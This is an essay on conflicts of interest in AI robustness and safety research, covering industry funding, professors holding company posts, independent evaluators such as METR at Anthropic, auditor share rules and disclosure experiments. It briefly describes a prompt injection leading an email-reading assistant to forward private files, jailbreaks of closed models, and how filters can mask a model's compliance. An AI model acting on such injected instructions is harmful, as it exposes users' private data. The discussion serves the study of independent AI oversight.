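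A robustness professor who keeps a company's gift in reserve might hesitate to propose a study that would embarrass the donor, even if the donor has asked for nothing. Princeton University's *Industry's Influence on Academia* (2020), a set of discussion notes, describes gifts as a safety net that a professor can save for an excellent student. It also describes no-strings gifts as possible, but less common than gifts made to pursue a proposal the professor has written.

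Google used similar reasoning when the Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit, published work critical of it. Google questioned the work on the ground that Oracle funded the group and stood to gain from harm to the company.

If the influence is unconscious, a competing interest statement does little to stop it. Authors can't declare an effect they haven't noticed, and readers don't know how far to adjust for it. Abdalla and Abdalla therefore see a declaration as a sign of a problem. They prefer what the ethicist Daniel Goldberg calls sequestration, which means "eliminating or at least severely curtailing relationships" between companies and the professionals involved. Stucke and Bentley, writing about scholarship in fields such as antitrust law, also consider transparency necessary but insufficient. Readers can discount conflicted papers, but they also need new, opposing ideas from people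 without conflicts.

Abdalla and Abdalla accept that a complete break between universities and technology companies may be impossible, and instead suggest separating AI ethics from the traditional computer science department. They consider company money for technical problems "likely more acceptable", but think anyone studying the technology's effect on society should be financially independent. In the meantime, they want researchers to list all their funding online, and ask whether companies should pay into national funding bodies or departments instead of to individual professors.

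Robustness research falls on both sides of that line. Proving that a small change to a photograph cannot alter a model's answer is a technical problem. Measuring how often a chatbot explains how to make a poison also helps the public judge whether a product is dangerous. The same professor may do both in one year, but under a strict reading of the rule, a developer could pay for only the first project.

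### Industrial selection

A company can bias a field even if its money doesn't influence the researchers who receive it. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe industrial selection, in which companies support researchers whose honest views and methods already suit them, without interfering in their work. Those researchers can publish more and advance faster, and some become editors and reviewers who judge other researchers' work. This happened in research on drugs for irregular heartbeats, where pharmaceutical companies funded and promoted only scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective.

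Bak-Coleman and colleagues take most of their examples of company influence from social media and none from robustness research, so applying their argument here is an inference. Imagine 20 robustness labs that each publish two papers a year. Ten of them run quick automated attacks and report an average attack success rate of 5%. The other ten give skilled people several days to break the same models and report 50%. The average across all 40 papers is 27.5%. A developer that sincerely prefers the automated method, because it is cheap and easy to repeat, then funds the first ten labs, and they double their output. The average across the resulting 60 papers falls to 20%, although no model has become safer and no researcher has changed a method or a result.

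Competing interest statements would not repair that average. Each funded paper would truthfully declare a grant that had changed nothing in it.

Selection could also work the other way. A developer that wants to find its flaws before criminals do has a reason to fund the ten labs with the stronger attacks. If those labs doubled their output, the average would rise to 35%. To find out which happens, someone would have to compare the earlier work of labs that developers funded with that of labs they turned down.

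### Drawing attention away from the product

Companies can also pay for sound research on causes of a harm other than their own products, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call industrial distraction. Coca-Cola funded studies of the link between inactivity and obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Both links are real, but the research drew attention away from sugar and cigarettes. Similarly, Facebook researchers argued in a study that users were more responsible for polarization than the company's algorithm was.

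In robustness research, the equivalent might be to fund work on malicious users instead of work on product design, though this is again an inference, not a documented practice. For example, if an AI assistant can read a customer's email and send messages, a prompt injection could make it forward private files. Researchers in one project might study how attackers word their instructions and how to recognise and block them. Researchers in another might study whether an assistant that reads strangers' emails should be able to send anything without the customer's approval. The second project is more likely to lead to a less convenient product, or to a regulation that requires one.

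A single grant for the project on attackers would not be evidence of distraction, because the project could still be excellent and prevent thefts. The overall balance of funding would be more informative. If developers paid for 20 studies of attackers for every study of their own design choices, while public funders supported the two equally, distraction would be a reasonable explanation.

### Control over the design of a study

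Small decisions about method can also favour a company. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the standards of proof in two studies of Facebook. In one, company researchers looking for benefits to users' well-being accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, which means that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large less than 10% of the time. The other study, a collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election, used a stricter standard because it tested many effects. It estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The p-value was 0.015 before the correction for multiple tests and 0.076 after it, so the researchers did not count the effect as significant, although it would have met the standard used in the well-being study.

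That comparison is suggestive at best, because the two papers appeared 14 years apart and had different authors, and correcting for multiple tests is good practice. But it shows how much a result can depend on a choice that most readers never notice. A robustness researcher makes a similar choice when deciding how many tries an attacker gets, because more tries mean a higher attack success rate. A developer that gave a lab only enough free access for one try per request would determine much of the result in advance.

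The election research also shows what can happen when a company controls the system under study. Meta chose two academic leaders who already had ties to it, and every experimental design needed its approval. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". During the research, Meta took 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content on its platforms, and the journal's reviewers did not know about them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters in a factory only while someone measures its pollution. Hypothetically, an AI developer could strengthen a model's filters while a professor tests it, and a professor who can reach the model only through the developer's service would struggle to notice.

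A ban on dual affiliation wouldn't solve that problem, because a professor with no company post would face the same filters. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want an "absolute firewall" between companies and universities, since collaboration can give academics data they could not otherwise get. They want laws that give independent researchers access, more public money, and penalties for authors who fail to declare ties, which they found happens regularly. Their account supports the critics' view of the problem more than it supports full separation.

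### Objections

Tobacco is an extreme comparison, and Abdalla and Abdalla grant that it is imperfect. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and the harms of an algorithm are harder to trace than a death from lung cancer. They also admit to choosing tobacco partly for the gut reaction it provokes, because early readers could not see how funding might sway research. That reaction may get readers to listen, but it isn't evidence about AI. Robustness research also differs in an important way, because a tobacco company could not remove the cancer risk from its cigarettes, whereas an AI developer can often fix a flaw once someone finds it. The developer therefore has a reason to pay for research that finds flaws, but less reason to want the findings published.

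Some of those early readers thought peer review was enough protection. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that medicine and public health also had peer review but did not rely on it to deal with conflicts of interest. Reviewers judge only the submitted paper, so they can't see the study that a professor decided against or the lab that never got a grant. Many AI safety papers also bypass journals. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* attributes this to slow publishers and to researchers who expect powerful AI soon and don't want to spend time writing papers.

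Replication protects against exaggerated claims better than peer review does, at least for some results. If a professor publishes a jailbreak, anyone with access to the same model can try it, so an exaggeration will not last long. A report that a model withstood every attack is much harder to check, because a failed attack may only mean that the tester did not try hard enough. Developers would also most like to see this result, so the case for separating the roles is stronger when researchers report that a model is robust than when they report a successful attack.

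Another objection to the counts at the four universities is that past funding is a weak sign of present influence. The broad measure counts a professor who had a summer internship 15 years ago the same as one who works for Google today. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that repeated, pleasant contact with a company's views makes a person more likely to adopt them, not that a graduate fellowship consciously biases someone a decade later. That is plausible, but their counts cannot test it, since they did not compare what professors with and without links went on to write. The objection is weak against counting current jobs, which come with a salary, a confidentiality agreement and the employer's review of papers, but strong against counting old fellowships and internships. Mohamed Abdalla, for example, had interned at Google, as the paper's acknowledgements disclose, before co-writing one of the field's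 best-known criticisms of company funding.

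## The case for professors holding both roles

A conflict of interest can be worth accepting if avoiding it would do more harm. People who defend dual affiliation think separating the roles would cut university researchers off from the most capable models and push many of them out of universities. They also want people who understand attacks to be involved when a company decides whether a model is ready.

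### Facebook's model of dual affiliation

In July 2018, Facebook named five professors who were joining its AI research lab, FAIR, while keeping posts at Carnegie Mellon, Oxford, Berkeley or the University of Washington. The announcement has no byline, but its author mentions having the same arrangement with New York University, as Yann LeCun did. Facebook argued that dual affiliation let researchers keep teaching, supervising students and publishing regularly, with "the freedom to control their own agenda". Facebook was also giving millions of dollars to the universities it hired from, so that professors could spend less time raising money and more time with students.

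LeCun told reporters that Facebook took only one or two people from each university. "We don't hire five people from the same university," he said, according to GeekWire, adding that the company was "not too possessive" about intellectual property. He contrasted this with Uber, which had hired about 40 researchers from a Carnegie Mellon robotics centre in 2015 in what he said people saw as "kind of a takeover". Vanian (2018) reported in *Facebook's Pursuit of AI Smarts Leads It to Opening New Research Labs* that LeCun said it "would be stupid if by establishing ourselves there, we kill the pipeline", since Facebook needed universities to keep producing graduates it could hire.

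That self-interest makes the promise more believable than a general statement of goodwill. But it doesn't fully answer Ed Lazowska's point about the tragedy of the commons, because each company still does best if it hires professors while other companies leave professors to teach.

The university job was usually the part-time one. LeCun spent 80% of his time at Facebook, which left one day of a five-day week for New York University. Jitendra Malik, who said Facebook's researchers were free to choose their subjects and publish unflattering results, also spent most of his time at the company. He told Axios that he had paid his "dues to academia".

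Murray Shanahan, who held both a chair at Imperial College London and a job at DeepMind, was more guarded. Before joining, he had wondered whether he could still speak to the press as freely as a full-time academic. After a year his verdict was "so far, so good", according to *Is the academy too close to Silicon Valley?* (Matthews, 2018). When Matthews asked DeepMind whether it restricted what professors with joint posts could publish, a spokeswoman did not answer.

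Malik and Shanahan knew their working conditions far better than any outsider, so their accounts deserve some weight. But both were employees at the time, and neither gave an example of a researcher publishing something that seriously hurt the company.

Facebook and LeCun also compared dual affiliation with long-standing practice in medicine and law, where many professors see patients or clients. The comparison works for how professors divide their time, but less well for conflicts of interest, because a surgeon who teaches does not usually publish safety tests of the hospital's products. A robustness researcher at an AI developer is more like a medical professor who works for a drug company and studies its drugs.

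### What became of the model at Meta

For some years, FAIR was about as open as LeCun had said. The Next Web (2020) reported that the lab published almost all its work and released most of its code. LeCun had insisted on open research at the lab, but Facebook benefited too, since openness attracted talented staff and gave the company influence over what other researchers worked on.

Facebook, now Meta, has since cut about 600 positions from its AI division, in October 2025, and by November LeCun was planning to leave. Smith (2025) interpreted his plans as reflecting a disagreement about the role of research in an industry increasingly driven by product deadlines. LeCun still holds both company and university roles. Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun* lists him as Meta's chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025 and describes him as executive chairman of a new company, AMI Labs, and a professor at New York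 University.

When Meta hired robustness professors more recently, its approach looked different from the 2018 model. It recruited the three Virtue AI founders together, from three universities. About three months later, it announced that it was parting with the start-up's staff. It is unclear whether Meta would still offer a new professor the terms LeCun described.

Professors also disagree about whether such posts have become rarer at AI companies generally. In *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025), some said nothing had changed. Anasse Bari of New York University thought the posts had become rarer because companies now offer millions of dollars for a full-time commitment and care more about proprietary work.

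### What outsiders can and cannot test

Access to company resources is a stronger argument for holding both roles in robustness research than in much of computer science. According to Yue, companies can give researchers money, data, engineers, collaborators, and technical problems they might not otherwise know about. Researchers who study attacks benefit most from access to the company's models.

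Anyone can download an open-weight model, because its developer has released the numbers that determine its behaviour. A researcher can then calculate how each change to a prompt affects the chance of a harmful answer, retrain the model, or remove a defence to measure its effect. With a closed model, an outsider can only send requests through the developer's service and read the replies.

That is still enough to find many attacks, as Zou, Kolter and their colleagues showed with their 2023 jailbreaks. In 2026, outsiders can also attack closed models in public contests such as Gray Swan's.

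Defences are harder to study from outside. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1% of an attacker's requests. The model may be refusing the other 99% itself, or it may be complying with half of the requests while a separate filter blocks 98% of the harmful answers (0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01). An outsider measures the same attack success rate in both cases, but an attacker who found a way around the filter would still succeed only 1% of the time in the first case and half the time in the second. An employee could distinguish the two cases by switching the filter off.

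Outsiders usually cannot test a model before its release unless the developer invites them. Even critics of the move to industry accept that early access matters. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier and Chandar, 2026) notes that company researchers use models months ahead of those available to the public. A developer can also study real attacks in its customers' traffic, but it could not simply give those records to a university because they contain private conversations.

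The strength of the argument therefore depends on the project. A professor with only a university post can often show that a released chatbot has a weakness, but will probably need the developer's help to learn why a defence works or whether the next model will be safer.

### Access and grant programmes

Developers offer some of that help without employing anyone, but the standard programmes are modest. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in credits for using its models. At one cent per call, that pays for 100,000 calls, or 100 tries at each of 1,000 requests. At ten cents per call, it pays for only ten tries at each. The most important tests use up the credits fastest, because they need longer prompts and more capable models, which cost more.

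Credits also give researchers only more of the access that every customer has. They don't let researchers see the model's internal workings or turn off a filter, and credits alone don't suspend the developer's terms of service. Researchers who ask a model for forbidden answers as part of their work may still need permission, or risk losing their accounts. Deeper access depends on individual agreements, which can cover confidentiality, what researchers may test, and when they can publish the results.

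Grants can be much larger. In December 2023, OpenAI announced a $10 million programme for research on the safety of highly capable AI, with grants of $100,000 to $2 million for university labs, nonprofits and individuals. It also offered graduate students one-year fellowships worth $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research. OpenAI disbanded the team behind the programme the following May. A lab that relies on a company's money for a five-year project has to allow for such changes.

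Facebook's 2018 funding combined gifts to universities with some say over what was studied. It planned to support doctoral students who would either work with FAIR's own researchers or study "topics of interest to FAIR" under their professors. Its Paris lab was raising the number of doctoral students in one such scheme from 15 to 40. When DeepMind hired seven Oxford academics in 2014, three of whom remained professors there, Google gave their departments a "significant seven-figure sum", as Matthews reported. If a company pays universities partly because it has hired their staff, a ban on dual affiliation could also cost the universities that income.

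But a programme that a developer controls can produce the industrial selection that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe. When Facebook restricted access to its data in 2018, Anja Bechmann, who studies social media at Aarhus University, feared that only "the lucky few", mostly famous scholars at famous American universities, would get in, and that Facebook would in effect choose the questions and the team. A professor whom the developer pays has a stronger tie to it than one who receives free credits, but both depend on its approval.

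### What a ban might do

If universities banned part-time company posts, some professors would leave the company and others the university. The argument for dual affiliation depends on many of them choosing the company, which the pay makes plausible. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a Becker Friedman Institute paper covering 42,000 AI researchers in the United States, found that the earnings needed to be in the top 1% rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry between 2001 and 2019, but only from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. From about 2017, researchers moved to industry at a faster rate, and those who stayed in universities earned a growing share of their income from second jobs.

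Reporting from 2026 suggests that the pressure has increased. According to 张, Joey Gonzalez of Berkeley said that faculty departures had risen sharply that year and that the knock-on effects were far more serious than most people realised. He described a healthy cycle in which academics go to industry, learn things they could not have learned at a university, and bring them back to the classroom, but he doubted it would continue. He said that someone with a company's computing power would find it very hard to go back to working with graduate students who had very little equipment.

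AI companies are also recruiting outside computer science. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reported that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors since May. The News International's article on the Stanford business school dean's worries about AI labs noted that two of the school's professors are away this academic year.

In 2018, Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, told Matthews that he lost 10 to 15 of about 200 faculty to industry each year and gained around five from it. He still presented the movement between academia and industry to recruits as an advantage, since they could make "round trips".

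A rough calculation suggests that a ban on holding both roles could reduce published research even if most of the affected professors stayed at their universities. Suppose a full-time professor writes ten papers a year and one with a company post writes seven. A professor who gives up the company post adds three papers a year. One who leaves the university drops from seven papers to about 2.5 if output falls by 65%, the average decline the Becker Friedman Institute found. The ban would then reduce the total if more than about 40% of the professors left. The figure of seven is invented, and a count of papers doesn't measure which researchers are free to test which companies' models, the main concern of people who want separate roles.

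Some departures would also leave outsiders with less to test. Jennifer Chayes, dean of Berkeley's computing college, told The Information that talent moving to companies with closed models was weakening Western open-source AI. A doctoral student in Sanmi Koyejo's Stanford group had developed a well-regarded open model, Marin 32B, before Koyejo went to Meta. Robustness researchers can examine a model like that completely, and they have fewer to study when the people who train such models stop releasing them.

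A ban might not empty universities. The Max Planck Society, a large German research organisation, did not allow joint appointments in 2018, and its president, Martin Stratmann, wanted to keep it that way. Yet it was hiring heavily from the United States for its institute for intelligent systems. But it could offer its directors unusual resources, so an ordinary computer science department might not be able to do the same. Bari has turned down many industry offers, and Frazier and Chandar explain in their essay why they also stayed in academia.

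A part-time post can also be a step towards leaving. In 2018, Zoubin Ghahramani was both a professor at Cambridge and chief scientist at Uber when the Uber job grew so demanding that he had to move to San Francisco. In such cases, dual affiliation may only delay a departure, but the delay still has value if doctoral students can finish their degrees in the meantime.

Schneier argues instead, in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, that universities should build strong institutions rather than bet on individuals. He points to the international collaboration behind the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors, whose success depended on large teams and decades of shared data and methods. Robustness research often needs less, since a professor and a few students can find an important attack. Losing one professor may therefore matter more to a robustness group, but another university can also replace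 the group more cheaply.

### Safety work inside companies

One safety argument for holding both roles is that a researcher inside the company might find a jailbreak months before a model's release, when the developer can still change the training data or delay the release. If a university team finds the same jailbreak a week after release, the developer can block it with a filter or train the next version to resist it, but people can use the jailbreak in the meantime. Some defences also have to be built into the product. A professor can publish a paper recommending that an AI agent ask for approval before it sends an email, but someone at the company has to persuade the product team to accept the inconvenience.

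Release decisions need similar expertise, and Zico Kolter's seat on OpenAI's board is one way of providing it. A full-time employee could do much of this work too, so the safety argument alone does not require anyone to keep a university post. But a professor with a secure university job can object to a release, or resign over it, at less personal risk than a colleague who depends on the company for a living. This advantage is smaller if the professor holds company shares that have not yet vested.

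After one of Uber's prototype self-driving cars killed a woman in Arizona, Matthews asked Ghahramani what he would do if he thought the company was releasing a system too soon. Ghahramani insisted that he would "speak out" about anything that went against his ethical standards. Shanahan did not expect such a dilemma at DeepMind, because he thought the company had a strong ethical culture. Both men sound sincere, but their answers are predictions about a situation neither had yet been in.

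Although Moore was running a university school and not working for a company, he said he would not normally criticise a specific company in public unless it was doing something really bad, because a complaint could affect a larger relationship. His example counts against the idea that keeping the two roles separate would make professors outspoken. It also makes it harder to believe that professors with company salaries would be more outspoken than he was.

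Expertise inside a company does not always help people outside it. Frazier and Chandar worry that society will lose the knowledge it needs to govern what the labs build. A professor who learns about a dangerous weakness at work may help fix it but be unable to tell a regulator or a class of students about it. The benefit of holding both roles is largest when the company acts on the professor's advice, and outsiders can seldom check whether it did.

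### Access without employment

If access is the main benefit, governments and developers could provide it without companies employing professors. Public computing is the least controversial option. It would let university groups train and attack large open-weight models, and it would address Gonzalez's complaint about equipment. But it would not give them access to the internals of closed models, so a professor with a thousand publicly funded processors would still have to send requests to ChatGPT through the same service as everyone else.

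Legal protection would address a different problem, which is that companies can threaten researchers who study them. Laura Edelson, then a doctoral candidate at New York University, co-created a browser extension that collected data about advertising on Facebook. Protocol's *Platforms vs. PhDs* (2021) recounts that the company sent her and her colleagues a cease-and-desist notice. Facebook's chief AI scientist was a professor at the same university, so the company welcomed one kind of research there while threatening another.

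Edelson studied a social network, but someone who jailbreaks a chatbot may also break the developer's terms. Under a legal safe harbour, developers would not sue good-faith testers or close their accounts if the testers followed agreed rules on privacy and reporting flaws. This would help most with attacks on released products, where outsiders already do good work, but it would not let outsiders compare a model with and without its filters.

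A law could require developers to give approved researchers an unfiltered version of a model, or time with it before release. The European Union's Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers a route to data from the largest online platforms. A similar rule for models would need secure facilities, because an unfiltered model can be dangerous if misused, and someone would have to decide who qualifies. Researchers would also need a way to confirm that the version they tested was the one customers use. If those conditions were met, few measurements would require a professor to hold a company job.

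Required access would be less useful to professors who want to build defences. They need to change how a model is trained, see what breaks, and try again, often with the engineers who know the system. A visiting researcher could do some of this under a contract without becoming an employee, but the confidentiality terms might be much the same as an employee's.

### Freedom to publish

Malik's defence of dual affiliation relied on the freedom to publish, which a company can reduce later. LeCun's lab had that freedom partly because it worked on long-term problems, at some distance from Facebook's products. Research on the products was less free. In 2014, Facebook and Cornell researchers provoked a public outcry by publishing a study in which they had altered the emotional content that more than 600,000 users saw. Aleksandr Kogan, who worked with Facebook until 2015 and later became notorious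 for his role in the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, told Matthews that the company then "clamped down hard on anything being published".

Kogan had his own grievances with Facebook, so his account needs some caution. But a robustness researcher who tests a company's chatbot is closer to the people who studied Facebook's users than to those who worked on image recognition at FAIR. So even if FAIR published almost everything in 2020, that is weak evidence that an employee today could publish a serious weakness in a product.

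The wider figures also suggest that moving to industry changes what researchers make public. Those who move permanently publish fewer papers and file 530% more patents a year, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. A patent discloses an invention but lets its owner control who may use it, and no one would patent a failed safety test. These figures describe people who have left universities, so the change may be smaller for someone who keeps a post there.

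If a developer becomes more restrictive, a professor can resign and return to full-time university work. The professor is then free to choose new projects, but results obtained as an employee will usually remain confidential.

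## The case for allowing ties under declared limits

People who take a middle position consider ties to AI developers too common and too useful to ban. They want researchers to declare every tie and accept further limits on the riskier ones. Declaration is already the usual starting point in other fields. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy includes it. People who hold this position also favour agreeing on terms in advance. For example, a professor can settle the right to publish before joining a company, instead of resigning when the company becomes more restrictive.

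### Tools for limiting a conflict

The mildest tool is a declaration of the tie. A useful declaration includes the company's name, the kind of tie, the dates and roughly how much the author received, because "the author has consulted for industry" could describe one paid afternoon or half a salary. Declaring a tie takes almost no effort, but it doesn't change the research, so readers have to work out for themselves what difference the tie made.

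An independent co-author or a replication by another group brings in someone without a tie, but how much this helps depends on what that person gets to decide. Suppose a professor who works for a developer reports that attacks on its model succeed 2% of the time. If outsiders run the same attacks on the same requests and also get 2%, they have confirmed the count but still don't know whether a stronger attack would have reached 40%. To find out, they need to choose their own attacks.

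Under a recusal rule, a professor employed by OpenAI could work on robustness in general but would have to stay out of any test that includes OpenAI's models or a competitor's. A narrower version would let the professor help design an attack while colleagues chose the models and judged the answers. In a small group, though, full recusal could remove the test's only specialist, as it could on Kolter's committee.

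A guaranteed right to publish restricts the company rather than the professor. As in most sponsored research, the company may remove confidential information but can't block publication or change the paper's conclusions. A professor's own employment contract with a developer may well lack this guarantee.

A cooling-off period prevents people from moving straight from a company to work that judges it. It can also apply in the other direction. A professor who couldn't join a developer for a year after testing its model would have less to gain from pleasing the developer.

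Divestment is the strongest remedy for a financial interest because it ends the interest. But it doesn't address friendships, hopes of a job or a confidentiality agreement, so any ranking of remedies by strength is only approximate.

Under the middle view, a small research gift from several years ago might require one line of disclosure in a paper. A professor who currently draws a salary from a developer might also need an outside co-author for tests of its models, and one who owns shares in it might have to sell them or let someone else lead the tests. People who agree on the principle could still disagree about each of these requirements.

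### Dan Hendrycks's divestment

Dan Hendrycks gave up shares in Gray Swan during a political dispute in 2024. Gray Swan, which Zico Kolter co-founded, is a testing company rather than an AI developer. Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and hire outside auditors. Opponents pointed out that a company selling safety tests could profit from such a law.

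That July, Hendrycks announced that he was giving up his stake to send a clear signal and would keep advising Gray Swan without pay. He later challenged venture capitalists who opposed the bill to follow his example, since they also had investments to protect.

Giving up the shares ended his direct financial interest in the bill's effect on Gray Swan, but he remained an adviser to the company, and his nonprofit still wanted the same things from the legislature. The shares were never a very good explanation for his support of regulation, because his centre had organised a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, more than a year before the dispute about his stake.

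Outsiders could not tell how much money he had given up, because Gray Swan was a young private company and its shares had no market price. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so outsiders also never learned how much business it would have brought the company.

### Share ownership rules for auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety claims, much as accountants check a company's finances. Under their proposal, the lead auditor could not directly own any shares in the audited company. Everyone else on the audit could own shares but would have to disclose them.

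The rule is a compromise, because many experts on the most capable models hold shares in the companies that make them, and Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding them all would leave too few qualified auditors. They also note that former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares at short notice. Lead auditors would have to disclose indirect conflicts, but the proposal leaves difficult cases, such as shares held through an index fund, to more detailed standards.

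Brundage and colleagues are similarly flexible about waiting periods. If a long wait would exclude too many people, they would let a recent employee of the developer do a narrow technical job on the audit, but not lead it. They recognise that a lead auditor might lead in name only while a subcontractor does the real work. They don't think this defeats the rule, and they suggest making lead auditors sign their findings.

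A robustness paper could follow the same rule. A professor with OpenAI shares could contribute to a test of ChatGPT but not lead it. The risk that someone else would lead in name only would be greater than in an audit, because a paper's first author is often a doctoral student and the professor who directs the project is listed last. The rule would therefore have to cover whoever chose the models and attacks, wherever that person's name appeared.

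Shares are only one kind of financial interest. Brundage and colleagues report that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and forbids payment that depends on the results. They consider this insufficient, since an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work or continued access. In other industries, a client that provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. Brundage and colleagues think the limit might have to be higher for AI auditors because there are so few leading AI developers.

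Their proposal would also have auditors disclose advisory ties. That matters in a case like Kolter's, because a rule that covered only shares would not apply to a director who owned none.

Some of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. These organisations know the practical problems well, but they would have more work if audits became standard. The paper lists the affiliations on its first page and says that authorship does not mean agreement with every claim.

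### METR's terms at Anthropic

In October 2026, the nonprofit METR began working inside Anthropic on terms that combine several of these tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promised METR's team "employee-like access" and said METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. It also said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions.

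METR had worked under much weaker terms before. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and to redact anything in it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. Those changes did not alter any conclusion.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came two weeks after that review and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers".

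The review that Anthropic could have vetoed was published uncut, while the later assessment was published without much of its evidence. The most likely reason is that Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas METR's later team saw far more material that the company wanted to keep secret. A contract that grants broad access may therefore lead to a less complete publication.

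EconoTimes reported that Anthropic could redact "certain sensitive findings". For the November assessment, METR said the company could redact any non-public information, a much wider category. Keeping secrets from other developers may slow a dangerous race, but it also protects Anthropic's business, and an outsider cannot tell which reason justified a particular redaction.

METR could partly make up for this because it had the right to say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least knew which conclusions they had to take on trust.

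Critics doubt that any terms could make METR independent enough. A month before Anthropic announced the arrangement, Gyges (2026) wrote in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Gyges also quoted METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a research centre that hosted some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted, and a ban on owning shares doesn't address that kind of tie.

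Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for having evaluators work inside AI companies. Outside testers have often received a model only shortly before its release, and by then some of the worst risks may already have arisen during the company's internal use. Apollo had an interest in the argument because it was taking steps to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the point about timing is sound.

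Funding from the company being evaluated is a separate problem. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund. A similar fund could replace individual companies' gifts to professors, provided the companies did not choose the recipients.

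### Could a professor's contract copy these terms?

A university could copy most of METR's terms if it kept the professor on its own payroll. The METR team has access like that of Anthropic's employees, but METR employs the team and publishes its work. A professor with a part-time job at a developer, by contrast, has a manager there and perhaps unvested shares. The closest equivalent to METR's arrangement would be a visiting post in which the university paid the salary and signed the agreement, and the developer supplied a desk, a laptop and access to its models.

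The agreement could give the developer a month to request redactions, list the permitted reasons and rule out a veto. It could also let the professor say in the paper that the developer had removed something and whether the conclusions depended on it. An ordinary employment contract could allow this disclosure too, since it reveals no secrets. The disclosure would help readers more than a statement that the author works for the company.

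However, redaction does more damage to a scientific paper than to a risk assessment. METR can publish a conclusion and ask readers to trust its judgement about evidence they can't see, but a reviewer can't properly assess a new defence if the developer has removed the description of how it works. Redaction would do less damage to a paper about an attack on a released chatbot, because other researchers could try the attack themselves. METR's terms would therefore work better for a professor who assesses a developer's safety than for one who builds defences with its engineers.

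A professor would also have less bargaining power than METR. Anthropic has publicly committed to outside evaluators, so ending METR's access would attract attention, but it could decline to renew one professor's visit without anyone outside noticing.

### Experiments on declaring a conflict

All of these arrangements rely partly on declarations, which experiments suggest can backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people did not discount advice from biased advisers enough, and that advisers who disclosed a conflict gave more biased advice. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title gives the full numbers for two experiments.

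In the first experiment, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon acted as advisers or estimators. The estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars, which they saw for about ten seconds each from about three feet away. The advisers could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and sent the estimators a suggested value. Estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate guess, and one group of advisers was paid on the same basis. The other advisers earned more, up to $5.50, when the estimator guessed too high. Some of the estimators paired with these conflicted advisers saw a note in large bold type disclosing how the adviser was paid.

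The second experiment gave estimators a better chance to protect themselves. The 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, using photographs and details such as floor area. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers who had to declare their incentive wrote the declaration by hand.

| Average result | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict not declared | Conflict declared |
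|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: advice above adviser's own estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Coins: size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Coins: estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Houses: advice above adviser's own estimate | $1,142 to $3,840 | $31,351 | $51,562 |
| Houses: estimator's earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

(The house experiment had two groups of advisers paid for accuracy, one of which declared it. Estimators in both groups earned the same.)

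Declaring the conflict made the advice worse in both experiments. Cain suggests two reasons. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate, which Cain calls strategic exaggeration. An adviser may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned (moral licensing). *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in later experiments.

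In the house experiment, declaring a conflict led estimators to take about $14,000 more off the advice, but the advisers had raised it by about $19,000. Estimators who were warned earned over a third less than those who were not.

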